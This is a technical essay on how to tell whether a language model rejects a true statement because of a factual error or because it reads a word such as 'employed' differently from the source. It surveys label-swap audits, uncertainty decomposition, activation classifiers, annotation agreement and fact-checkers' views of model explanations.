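The swapped scores probably exaggerate the models' reliance on familiar meanings. He and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts still contained some original label names in the instructions and definitions, so the models received conflicting directions. The audit by Mishra and colleagues may have the same problem, since they left the text of each entry unchanged. In an earlier version of the Pakistani codebook, the entry for riots begins "A riot is a violent clash", which makes little sense under the label "assassination". A cleaner audit would remove the old names from the definitions.

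Interpreting a model's score after a swap also requires knowing which answers counted as correct. Mohammadi and colleagues tried every assignment of three definitions to three labels in a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, for which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct assignment and an average of 0.74 with the others. But they don't make clear whether they scored answers after the swaps against the original labels or the reassigned ones. GPT-4 mostly ignored the new definitions if they used the original labels, and mostly followed them if they used the reassigned labels.

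Under one of their altered definitions, a sentence follows from another if it is "possibly" true given the other, rather than necessarily true. A model that applied this literally should have changed many of its answers, but GPT-4 scored 0.83 with both the slightly altered definitions and the correct ones. When the definitions were plainly contradictory, it declined to answer. A tester should record such refusals separately from ordinary wrong answers because, unlike those, they show that the definition affected the model's response.

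Swapping the definitions cut GPT-4's score on a fact-checking task from 0.32 to 0.16. The three smaller models scored at most 0.13 even with the right definitions, which is too low for a swap to reveal much about how they do the task.

### Seven tests for a codebook

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) had already included swapped labels in a set of seven tests. The first four need no answer key, so a researcher can run them before anyone labels a text.

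| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Legal labels | Answer only with labels from the codebook |
| Definition recovery | Name the label when given its definition word for word |
| Examples from the codebook | Correctly label examples copied from the prompt |
| Order | Give the same labels when the categories appear in another order |
| Exclusion rule | Withhold a label only when a rule excludes it and the text meets the rule |
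| Generic labels | Classify texts when the labels are names like "LABEL_1" |
| Swapped labels | Follow the definitions after the labels change places |

Three of the four models tested, all with 7 to 12 billion parameters, did well on the first three tests, which mostly require matching text in the prompt, much like reciting a definition. All four were sensitive to the order of the categories. Two models went on to the last three tests. They did poorly with the exclusion rule, and did worse with generic or swapped labels than with the original ones.

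The exclusion test uses a rule that a model can't have learned in training. Halterman and Keith added a note to a category saying that it didn't apply if the document discussed an elephant, and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. The model should withhold the label only when both additions are present. It has to answer correctly in all four combinations, so it fails if it always ignores the note or if it reacts to any mention of elephants.

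A tester could do the same with "employed", starting with a firm that has 600 people on its payroll and the statement "The firm employed more than 500 people", which the model accepts. The tester then adds a rule that a firm with an elephant in its logo employs nobody, and a detail that this firm's logo has an elephant in it. The model should change its verdict to "false" only if both additions are present. A model that passes can follow an arbitrary rule about "employed", so it is less likely to have overlooked the source's rule about agency workers.

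Halterman and Keith also read some of Mistral-7B's answers. The model labelled a manifesto sentence in favour of education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook entry for that label read "This category excludes education". For a report of an event that fitted the definition of a demonstration, it answered "rally", a word in the first sentence. If a model's answers follow words in the passage even when the definition requires a different answer, the model is probably matching words.

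### How far the results carry over to stronger models

The models in the reassignment audit were open ones of 7 to 70 billion parameters, well behind the best models of late 2026. Size alone didn't bring a clear improvement within that range. In a smaller version of the audit, with 200 texts of each kind and one rearrangement, the results were:

| Model | Followed the definition: protests, Pakistan, manifestos | Kept the original label: protests, Pakistan, manifestos |
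|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.5%, 6.0%, 3.0% | 56.0%, 15.5%, 28.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.0%, 18.0%, 7.0% | 45.5%, 32.5%, 31.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5%, 24.5%, 0.0% | 57.0%, 45.0%, 49.5% |

Casanova and colleagues likewise found that larger models weren't consistently easier to correct. Definitions and examples corrected 44.2% of the errors of a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, but only 31.3% of those of Llama 3.1 70B. Asking again over three turns, adding examples, then the definition, and then a request to reconsider, raised the share of errors corrected only from 7.5% to 18.7%. The model that was easiest to correct was also the easiest to mislead, and one unsuitable definition of hate speech turned 21% of its correct answers into wrong ones. This suggests that the model applies the definitions it is given, since a model that does so should apply bad ones too.

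The strongest models follow an explicit redefinition in a short prompt almost every time, so they would probably do much better than Mistral-7B in a reassignment audit. But a short prompt with one new meaning is easier to follow than a codebook with 49 categories. A strange redefinition is also easy to notice, whereas the source's definition of "employed" differs from the usual one only for a small group of workers. A model could pass the audit and still overlook that difference.

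*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested more recent models on a related skill. The models judged 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with versions made false by deleting a phrase or replacing words.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
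| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56.3% |

A model that guessed would average 50%. Most of these models rejected nearly everything, which looks more like a bias towards "false" than knowledge of the terms. Ejaz and colleagues also read a sample of the reasons the models gave. When GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejected a correct definition, its criticism was accurate but too strict in 62% of cases. For the other models the figure was 2% to 14%, and the rest of their rejections were based on a misreading or an invented fault.

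The prompt may explain part of this. As printed, it reads "Is this technical definition correct?" and has a place for the definition but none for the term. Given only a description of a variable that sets a neural network's structure and training, a model can't tell whether it is meant to define "hyperparameter" or something else, and might reasonably reject it. Some shortened definitions may also be acceptable, so accepting them isn't always a mistake.

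One of the errors shows that a model asked to restate a definition may fill it in from memory. The standard defines standby redundancy as keeping spare parts inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". Ejaz and colleagues deleted those last four words, but GPT-5.2 explained the definition as though they were still there, and accepted it. With "employed", the tester should check that the model's restatement includes the agency workers, because the model couldn't have supplied that part from the word's usual meaning.

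### The recite-and-apply procedure

A tester can combine these ideas in five steps. Every prompt includes the source's definition that "employed" covers everyone on the firm's payroll and everyone an agency supplies to it. Each step uses a fresh conversation, and the cases involve a different business, so a mistake about the invented firm can't affect them.

| Step | Question | Answer by the source's definition |
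|---|---|---|
| Recite | Whom does "employed" cover, according to the definition? | People on the payroll and agency workers |
| Classify clear cases | Ben is on a bakery's payroll. Does the bakery employ him? | Yes |
| | Cara buys bread there. Does the bakery employ her? | No |
| Classify borderline cases | An agency pays Ana and supplies her to the bakery. Does the bakery employ her? | Yes |
| | Dev runs his own business and bills the bakery for repairing its ovens. Does the bakery employ him? | No |
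| Swap labels | "Contracted" now has the definition above, and "employed" covers people who bill the firm for their own work. Which word describes Ben? | Contracted |
| Return to the disputed statement | Did the firm employ more than 500 people at the end of 2024? | True |

Borderline cases are ones that the definition settles but that people might classify differently without it. They matter most, because a model that relies on the usual meaning can still classify Ben and Cara correctly. The tester should leave out cases that the definition doesn't settle, such as someone an agency has promised to the bakery but not yet sent. About ten borderline cases are enough, since a model that guesses would get ten yes-or-no questions all right only about once in a thousand tries. The correct answer should be "no" for half of them, in case the model tends to say "yes".

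It also helps to ask about the borderline cases without giving the definition. If the model still says that the bakery employs Ana, it already used "employed" as the source does, so a disagreement about meaning is unlikely to explain the original rejection.

The swap is the hardest step and should count for less than the borderline cases. A model may fail to call Ben "contracted" because the instruction seems unreasonable, yet still apply a sensible definition of "employed" correctly. If the model fails the swap, the tester can try neutral names such as "group A" and "group B", as in the generic label test.

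| Result | How to interpret a remaining verdict of "false" |
|---|---|
| The model can't restate the definition | It may not have taken the definition in. Move it closer to the question and start again. |
| It restates the definition but denies that the bakery employs Ana | It isn't applying the definition, so the verdict is no evidence of a factual disagreement. |
| It classifies the borderline cases correctly | It can apply the definition, so a wrong year, missing evidence or an arithmetic mistake is more likely. |

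A model that passes this check may still apply the definition to individual people but fail to apply it when adding up a workforce. Asking it to list the groups it counted will show whether it left the 95 agency workers out of the total despite the definition or put them in the wrong year.

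## Combining the tests and measuring how often the diagnosis is right

A tester can separate most of the reasons for a wrongful rejection by making two changes to the prompt, first each alone and then both together. One adds the source's definition. The other makes the facts unmistakable but leaves the disputed word undefined. For the firm, the tester can split the passage into two sentences: "On 31 December 2024 the firm had 430 people on its payroll. On 31 December 2024 it also had 95 agency workers." A model is then unlikely to put the 95 agency workers in the wrong year, but nothing in the passage settles whether "employed" covers them.

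### From a pattern of answers to a diagnosis

The first three columns below show the verdict under each version of the prompt. The fourth shows what the model's other answers should look like if the diagnosis is right.

| Definition added | Facts made plain | Both | Other answers | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | Correct figures, but agency workers left out of "employed" elsewhere too | Meaning |
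| False | True | True | A wrong year or number, with agency workers counted as employed elsewhere | Fact |
| False | False | True | A wrong year or number, and agency workers left out elsewhere | Both, each enough to cause the rejection |
| True | True | True | A small error of each kind | Both, neither enough alone |
| False | True | True | No figure for the agency workers, because the original prompt lacked it | Missing evidence |
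| False | False | False | Correct figures and classifications, but a wrong sum or label | Reasoning slip |
| False | False | False | Figures that fit the original records better than the answer key does | Faulty standard |
| Anything else | | | Answers that conflict, or that fit several rows | Undecided |

"True" and "false" here mean the model gave that verdict in at least 15 of 20 runs. A model answering at random would reach 15 for a given verdict about 2% of the time. The tester should fix this threshold before seeing any results and treat anything in between as undecided.

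The table works only if rewording the statement neutrally or adding an irrelevant definition leaves the verdict mostly unchanged, and if the model can apply the source's definition to people at other businesses.

When either change alone reverses the verdict, the model may have overlooked the agency workers. In that case, defining only "agency worker" should also reverse the verdict.

Several rows can fit the same rejection, so the tester should record every match instead of stopping at the first as Beesetty's program did.

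### The firm in numbers

Suppose three models reject the statement about the firm. The invented counts below show how many times each answered "false" in 20 runs.

| Prompt | Model with another meaning | Model with the wrong year | Model with both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first asked | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Neutral paraphrases | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Irrelevant definition | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Source's definition, agency workers included | 2 | 19 | 20 |
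| Payroll-only definition | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Facts made plain | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| Facts made plain, with the source's definition | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Separate question: how many agency workers at the end of 2024? | 95 | None | None |

The diagnosis for the model with another meaning is a disagreement about meaning. Its rejections fall from 18 to 2 when the prompt includes the source's definition, and an irrelevant definition has no such effect. It correctly rejects the statement 20 times under the payroll-only definition, since the statement is false if only the payroll counts. This shows that the model responds to what a definition covers. It also gives the right figures when asked for them separately. It is unlikely to have overlooked the agency workers, because it still rejects the statement 18 times when the plainer passage gives them their own sentence.

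Twenty runs are enough to distinguish 18 rejections from 2. The model's true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99% in the first case and from about 1% to 32% in the second, and these ranges don't overlap. A difference between 18 and 17 could easily be chance. All these runs concern one firm, so they can't show how the model reads "employed" in general.

The model with the wrong year accepts the statement after reading the plainer passage, but definitions make no difference. The model with both errors accepts the statement only when the tester corrects both. A tester who tried only the definition would see 19 and 20 rejections for these two models and couldn't tell them apart.

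### How much of the uncertainty comes from the reading

A formula from information theory puts a number on how much the verdict depends on the reading. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. If a model answers "false" with probability r and "true" otherwise, the entropy of its verdict, in bits, is

h(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

This is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if the two verdicts are equally likely. Let V be the verdict and M the reading that the prompt imposes. Then

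H(V) = I(V; M) + H(V | M).

H(V) is the total uncertainty about the verdict. H(V | M) is the average uncertainty left once the reading is fixed. Their difference, the mutual information I(V; M), is the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which reading applies.

The model with another meaning rejects the statement at a rate of 0.1 under the source's definition and 1.0 under the payroll-only definition. If the tester gives the two readings equal weight, the average rate is 0.55, and

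H(V) = h(0.55) ≈ 0.99

H(V | M) = ½ h(0.1) + ½ h(1.0) ≈ 0.23

I(V; M) ≈ 0.99 − 0.23 = 0.76 bits.

The model with the wrong year has a rate of 0.95 under both readings. Its total uncertainty is h(0.95), or about 0.29 bits. Fixing the reading removes none of that uncertainty, so I is 0.

The tester should not take 0 to mean a factual disagreement, because the model with both errors also scores 0, rejecting the statement every time under either definition. If the tester repeats the calculation with the plainer passage, this model's rates become 0.1 and, say, 1.0, and I rises to 0.76. But the model with the wrong year would also score high with that passage, as would a model with no errors, because any model that follows definitions should change its verdict when the definition changes the answer.

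Mutual information therefore measures how much the reading matters, given what the model takes the facts to be. The tester has to look at the verdicts the model gave without a definition to find out which reading it used. The model with another meaning rejected the statement 18 times when first asked, which is close to its 20 rejections under the payroll-only definition and far from its 2 under the source's definition.

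Hou, Liu and colleagues applied this calculation to language models in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023). Researchers had long used the same formula for groups of neural networks trained on one task, with the choice of network in place of M. In that case, the mutual information measures how much the networks disagree, and disagreement suggests that they lack knowledge. Training many large language models is too expensive, so Hou and colleagues kept one model and varied the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", another model wrote clarifications such as "'This country' refers to the US." The main model answered each clarified question ten times, and Hou and colleagues grouped answers with the same meaning before calculating the entropy. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, a later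 extension, also treats the mutual information as disagreement between interpretations.

Hou and colleagues treat the remainder, H(V | M), as an estimate of what the model doesn't know, though they acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition. Neither part of the formula detects a mistake that the model makes consistently. In the firm example, the model with the wrong year has a misleadingly low remainder of 0.29 bits because it is wrong in the same way nearly every time.

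### Why the tester has to supply the readings

The tester chose the equal weights, and the model's own weights could be very different. The 18 rejections in 20 would be expected if the model used the payroll-only reading 89% of the time, since 0.89 × 1.0 + 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.9. With those weights, I falls from 0.76 to 0.42 bits. The value of I would be 0 if the model always used the payroll-only reading, even though that reading would cause every rejection. Models often repeat a misreading consistently when a source redefines a common word, so a tester who waits for the verdict to vary may never detect it.

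Asking a model to list the possible readings doesn't reliably solve this problem. Hou and colleagues tested how well the mutual information identified ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a set of real search questions with different interpretations written by people. The AUROC was 0.717 with clarifications by GPT-4 and 0.898 with the human-written interpretations. On a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions, the figures were 0.813 and 0.967. The models in these tests are old, but a newer study explains why the problem could persist.

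*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) distinguishes the readings that a question allows from those that a particular model can answer. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film, but a model that knows only the 2016 film can give only one. The paper's method, CircleClar, asks a model several times to give every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question several times. CircleClar keeps the original answer if the model gives it again often enough.

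In seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, CircleClar recovered the set of answers better than the alternatives. But it can only check the answers that the model proposes at the start. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may never propose a reading it could have handled if someone had spelled it out. They also warn that a model can repeat the same factual error every time, which looks just like knowledge from the outside.

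The method needs changes before it can handle a true-or-false statement. Tang and colleagues treat two clarifications as equivalent if they lead to the same answer. A statement has only two possible answers, so every reading of "employed" that makes it true would be grouped together, whether it adds agency workers, freelancers or both. The tester would still have to write down the source's reading and compare it with each rival reading.

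Telling a model which reading is meant can also have no effect. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, gave six models 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, with and without a clarification of what the user meant. Clarification raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59.1% to 68.7%, but that of Qwen3-8B only from 33.1% to 33.7%. With clarification, 40.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right under some interpretation, so nearly 7% of all its answers were right only for an interpretation other than the one in the prompt. Baan and colleagues suggest that the model may default to the most familiar interpretation, perhaps because it lacks the facts for the others. A tester can check whether it lacks those facts by asking for them separately.

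To check whether a model misread a question, it is better to spell out each possible reading than to paraphrase the question. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) measure what they call input ambiguity by paraphrasing a question five times and calculating the entropy of the answers. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was asked "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?" and consistently answered "The Gangster", while the answer key had "The Kentuckian". Taparia and colleagues point out that the model could have interpreted "first movie" as the first credited role or the earliest appearance on screen, or had the facts wrong. If it gave the same answer to every paraphrase, their measure would be 0 in either case. Asking separately about the first credited role and the earliest appearance would be a better test.

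They also tried to measure gaps in knowledge directly, by fine-tuning five copies of a model and seeing how much the copies disagreed. On trivia questions, this disagreement predicted wrong answers no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.499 and 0.498 for two models. Among the answers that varied least across both paraphrases and repeated runs, 17% were still wrong.

### What a model's internal activations can add

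All these tests use only the model's written answers. Researchers who run a model themselves can also record its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text, and train a small classifier on them to predict whether an answer is correct. Researchers usually call these classifiers "probes", but the classifiers are unrelated to definition probes.

Activation classifiers can detect errors that a model's answers don't reveal. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared them with direct answers from two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On a set of true and false statements, GPT-J's direct answers were right 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a classifier using its activations was right 71.0% of the time. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the gap was less than one percentage point. Much of the classifiers' advantage came from calibration,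 meaning that answers they gave a 70% chance of being correct were correct about 70% of the time. The classifiers had also trained on many labelled examples that the models hadn't seen.

For the firm, such a classifier might flag a "false" that the model gives 20 times out of 20. But it wouldn't show whether the model had the wrong year or another meaning of "employed", because its training labels record only whether an answer matches the key, and either would cause a mismatch.

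In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026), Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues trained classifiers on three small models' answers to trivia questions. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and the classifier had to predict whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so the classifier couldn't succeed by noticing, for example, that wrong answers tended to be longer. The AUROC was 0.69 to 0.76 on new trivia questions, but 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things.

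Many names in PopQA are ambiguous, and the models sometimes asked which person the question was about. A program that compared each response with the expected answer marked these requests as incorrect, the same label it gave to an invented birthplace. The requests made up 4.0% of Gemma 2 2B's responses, 15.6% of Qwen2.5 3B's and 21.7% of Llama 3.2 3B's. On the trivia questions, they made up at most 1.35%. Bhandari and colleagues point out that these requests aren't factual errors, and suggest that they may partly explain the weaker results on PopQA.

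Researchers can also train a classifier to recognise ambiguous questions from a model's activations. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and obtained AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73 on AmbigQA, compared with about 0.54 for standard measures of uncertainty. On trivia questions and questions with conflicting evidence, the results ranged from 0.49 to 0.60. The paper also found that uncertainty predicts errors much better for clear questions than for ambiguous ones, since a model can be unsure simply because several answers are acceptable. However, detecting ambiguity doesn't show which interpretation the model used.

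A classifier for that purpose would need different training data. The tester could record a model's activations as it judges statements about many other firms, with the source's definition in half the prompts and the payroll-only definition in the other half, and train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier might then indicate which set the activations from the original prompt resemble more. None of these studies tried this, and the classifier might only learn to recognise the words of the definitions. Even if the classifier succeeded, that wouldn't show that the model uses the information the classifier found, so the tester would still need to change the definition and see whether the verdict changes.

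### Checking diagnoses against human judgments

Measuring how often a diagnosis is right requires some rejections whose causes have been established independently. Allen and Groth propose a benchmark in which experts identify clear cases of factual disagreement, disagreement about meaning, and agreement. They want it to include words such as "tall" and "fast", statements whose truth changes over time, and cases in which nobody disputes a word's meaning, to test whether a detector reports disputes that don't exist.

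For each rejection, annotators should judge separately whether the model disputes a fact and whether it takes a word differently from the source, answering "yes", "no" or "can't tell" to each question. If they had to choose between fact and meaning, they would misdescribe a model that has the wrong year and also takes a word to exclude agency workers. Annotators need to see the passage, the source's definition and the model's answers, but they shouldn't see the tester's diagnosis, which could influence theirs.

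The tester can also create rejections with a known cause, either by giving a model a hidden instruction to count only people on the payroll or by giving it a passage with the wrong year. This checks whether the procedure works at all. But artificial errors tend to be easier to find than natural ones, so success with them doesn't guarantee success with real rejections.

Krippendorff's alpha allows for chance agreement between annotators, as Cohen's kappa does, but works with any number of them:

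α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each attribute 90% of rejections to facts. By chance alone, they would disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. If they actually disagree on 10%, their raw agreement is an impressive 90%, but α is only 1 − 0.10/0.18 ≈ 0.44.

Some disagreements between annotators are mistakes and others are legitimate differences of interpretation. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell them apart. For 500 pairs of sentences, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained every label they chose. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error only if every annotator who had chosen it for that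 pair rejected their own explanations for it.

One sentence, for example, put the price of newspaper inserts as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece. Only one annotator labeled this as contradicting a price of up to $5, and that annotator later rejected their own explanation for the label. The label therefore counted as an error, although two of the other annotators accepted the explanation.

The annotators found errors of their own in 37.6% of the pairs. Agreement (alpha) was 0.35 at first, 0.50 without the labels that annotators had withdrawn, and 0.69 with only the labels that their colleagues accepted. Some of this increase was inevitable, because discarding labels that other people reject improves agreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had also chosen pairs that earlier annotators disagreed about, so ordinary data should contain fewer errors. But even after the annotators withdrew their mistakes,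 the pairs had 1.5 acceptable labels on average. A second round like this would suit rejections by a language model, because it lets annotators notice if they misread the definition themselves.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, break an annotator's error down further:

error = difficulty of the item + habits of the annotator + circumstances on the day.

If every annotator struggles with a statement, the statement or the definition may need rewriting. If one annotator always gets medical claims wrong, the likely cause is a lack of expertise. If an annotator labels the same claim differently on two occasions, the cause may be tiredness or distraction. Separating these causes requires several annotators, some of whom must label the same items twice. Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks where the correct answer can differ from person to person. They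 found evidence for all these sources of variation in the data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues.

Annotators may also have different concepts without realising it. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or one American politician, twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two people chosen at random agreed only about half the time.

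Marti and colleagues then grouped people whose answers followed similar patterns. The chance that two people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14% to 70% across the animals and from 13% to 33% across the politicians. Participants usually expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, even when hardly anyone did. A second experiment, with questions such as "Is a finch smart?", produced a similar number of groups.

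Two people can compare a finch with a whale differently and still identify every finch correctly, so these figures don't mean that people disagree about which birds are finches. The truth of most statements depends only on which things the words apply to. How much people overestimate agreement matters more for annotation. An annotator who thinks everyone counts agency workers as employed will see no need to check the definition, so the instructions should include it even when the word seems obvious.

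### Correcting the count for wrong diagnoses

Once people have established the cause of some rejections, the tester can measure two properties of a detector, whether it is a judge model or the whole battery of tests. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real disagreements about meaning that it detects. Specificity, q₀, is the share of other rejections that it correctly leaves alone. If θ is the true share of rejections that involve meaning, the detector should report a share of

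p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

which consists of correct detections and false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists have since used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models and gives a formula for the confidence interval.

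The correction can be applied to Allen and Groth's result, in which GPT-4o attributed 219 of 554 rejections, or 39.5%, to meaning. Nobody measured GPT-4o's sensitivity or specificity on that task, so the values here are only illustrations. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the corrected share is

θ = (0.395 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.295 / 0.7 ≈ 42%.

If the specificity is 0.7 instead, the result is 0.095 / 0.5 = 19%. The intervals below assume that people labelled 50 rejections of each kind.

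| Specificity | Corrected share | 95% interval | Correct detections | False alarms | Detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | 30% to 54% | 187 | 32 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 0% to 40% | 84 | 135 | 39% |

Specificity matters this much because any rejection that doesn't involve meaning can produce a false alarm. At a specificity of about 0.6, false alarms could account for the whole 39.5% even if there were no disagreements about meaning. When such disagreements are rare, the tester should therefore use more of the labelling budget on rejections with other causes, because these determine the specificity.

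The last column matters most to someone about to act on a diagnosis. With a specificity of 0.7, most of the statements the detector selected would be given a definition they didn't need. Correcting the overall share doesn't identify those statements, so the tester has to improve the detector, for example by running a definition probe on every rejection the judge model attributes to meaning.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, because a slight error in either rate changes the result greatly. Lee and colleagues also assume that annotators have settled their disagreements before the calculation starts. If the annotators used different definitions of "employed", the formula would count their disagreements as the judge's mistakes.

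The interval can also be too narrow because Allen and Groth's nine models all judged the same database entries. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) addresses a similar problem. GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers into similar and not similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling the papers 10,000 times, keeping all the pairs from each paper together. They also varied the sensitivity and specificity each time, because they had estimated both from only 164 pairs. The equivalent for Allen and Groth's data would be to resample the database entries, keeping all the models' rejections of each entry together.

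This method still assumes that the judge is equally reliable throughout the data. GPT-4o might detect a dispute over a word in a clear rationale by Claude 3 Opus but miss one in a muddled rationale by Mistral 7B. The labelled sample should therefore include enough rejections from every model to check whether the judge's error rates differ between models.

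## Using the model's reasons to justify an automated verdict

A tester reads a model's rationale to find out why it rejected a statement, but other people read it to decide what to do. An editor may delete a database entry that a model has rejected, or a fact-checker may publish the verdict with the model's reasons underneath. If the model rejected the statement because it understood a word differently from the writer, they may delete or publicly reject a statement that is true in the sense the writer intended.

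### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

| Cause of the rejection | Repair | What a wrong repair can do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Clearer evidence, or corrected data | Adding a definition leaves the model with the wrong year |
| Misreading | The source's definition in the prompt | "Correcting" the data to match the model makes true data false |
| Admissible alternative reading | A clearer statement, database relation or rule | Adding a definition to the prompt fixes the verdict but leaves human readers with the unclear sentence |

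Suppose an editor sees that a model counted 430 people at the invented firm and changes the recorded total from 525 to 430. The figure for 2023 still includes agency workers, so the database now shows a fall in employment that never happened.

Deleting entries can do more damage. The entry that chocolate is made from sugar is correct under Wikidata's description of the relation. If an editor deletes it because a model takes "made from" to cover only main ingredients, a search for foods that contain sugar will miss chocolate. The same model would probably reject other minor ingredients, so an editor who followed its verdicts would remove entries that people avoiding those ingredients need. Keeping only entries that both of two models approve makes this worse, because one model's narrow reading is then enough to remove an entry.

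When the model's reading is admissible, the source's definition belongs in the statement as well as in the prompt. If it is only in the prompt, the model will accept "The firm employed more than 500 people at the end of 2024," but a reader who uses Eurostat's definition will still think that more than 500 people were on the payroll. "The firm had more than 500 workers, including agency workers" avoids the problem. Changing a database relation takes more care, because a new description can make other entries wrong. For James II, it would be safer to move the one entry to "replaced by" than to redefine "followed by".

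Allen and Groth proposed different repairs for the two kinds of disagreement, but they did not measure the harm from choosing the wrong one. These examples show how that harm could happen, but not how often it does.

### What fact-checkers want from an explanation

In *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), ten professional fact-checkers from five continents described how they reach verdicts and what they would need from an automated tool. They wanted to be able to repeat the tool's steps, check its evidence and see what it was unsure about or couldn't find. Several compared this with their own articles, which link to the data and tools they used so that readers can redo the check.

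They preferred original sources, such as official statistics and court documents, to news reports about them. They also wanted a tool to point to the part of a document that supported its verdict. They found a confidence score much less useful. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another would have welcomed a score with a reason, such as doubts about the scientist behind a report.

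The fact-checkers disagreed about whether an explanation has to describe how the tool works. Some would accept clues that are easy to show readers, even if the tool had used something else. Others worried that the tool might give a made-up account of its method. The fact-checkers' own articles aren't a full record of their work either, because they write up a messy investigation as a clear argument.

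Warren and colleagues don't list definitions separately among the requirements they draw from the interviews, but nobody can repeat a check without knowing the definitions it used. It would help to adopt the practice of one Polish fact-checker, who puts a list of arguments at the top of an article. If the arguments don't fully justify the verdict, his team keeps working on the article. For example, "The firm had 430 people on its payroll" doesn't justify "false" unless the list also includes the definition that only people on the payroll count.

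### How readers respond to wrong explanations

Ordinary readers often don't check each source, though professional fact-checkers may. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Some participants saw only the claims, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw an explanation by the version of ChatGPT available at the time. ChatGPT also had the passages, and its explanations gave the correct answer 78% of the time.

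| What readers saw | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, the explanations helped readers as much as the passages did and took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, readers who saw its explanations did worse than those who had no help. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted it.

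These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate explanations have to be before they help readers more than the passages do. If a is the share of explanations with the right answer, the two are equally useful when

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) = 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a),

which gives a ≈ 0.70. Today's models should be well above that on similar claims, so their explanations probably help on average. This is little comfort to someone whose true statement the model has rejected, since a reader who usually finds the explanations reliable has less reason to check this one. The estimate also rests on small groups, with 16 people seeing each kind of help.

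Si and colleagues also gave some readers two ChatGPT explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. These readers relied less on wrong explanations, but were no more accurate overall than readers of the passages.

In 2024, DeVerna and colleagues published another early experiment, which is closer to the problem of wrongful rejection. ChatGPT's fact checks didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when it gave an unsure verdict.

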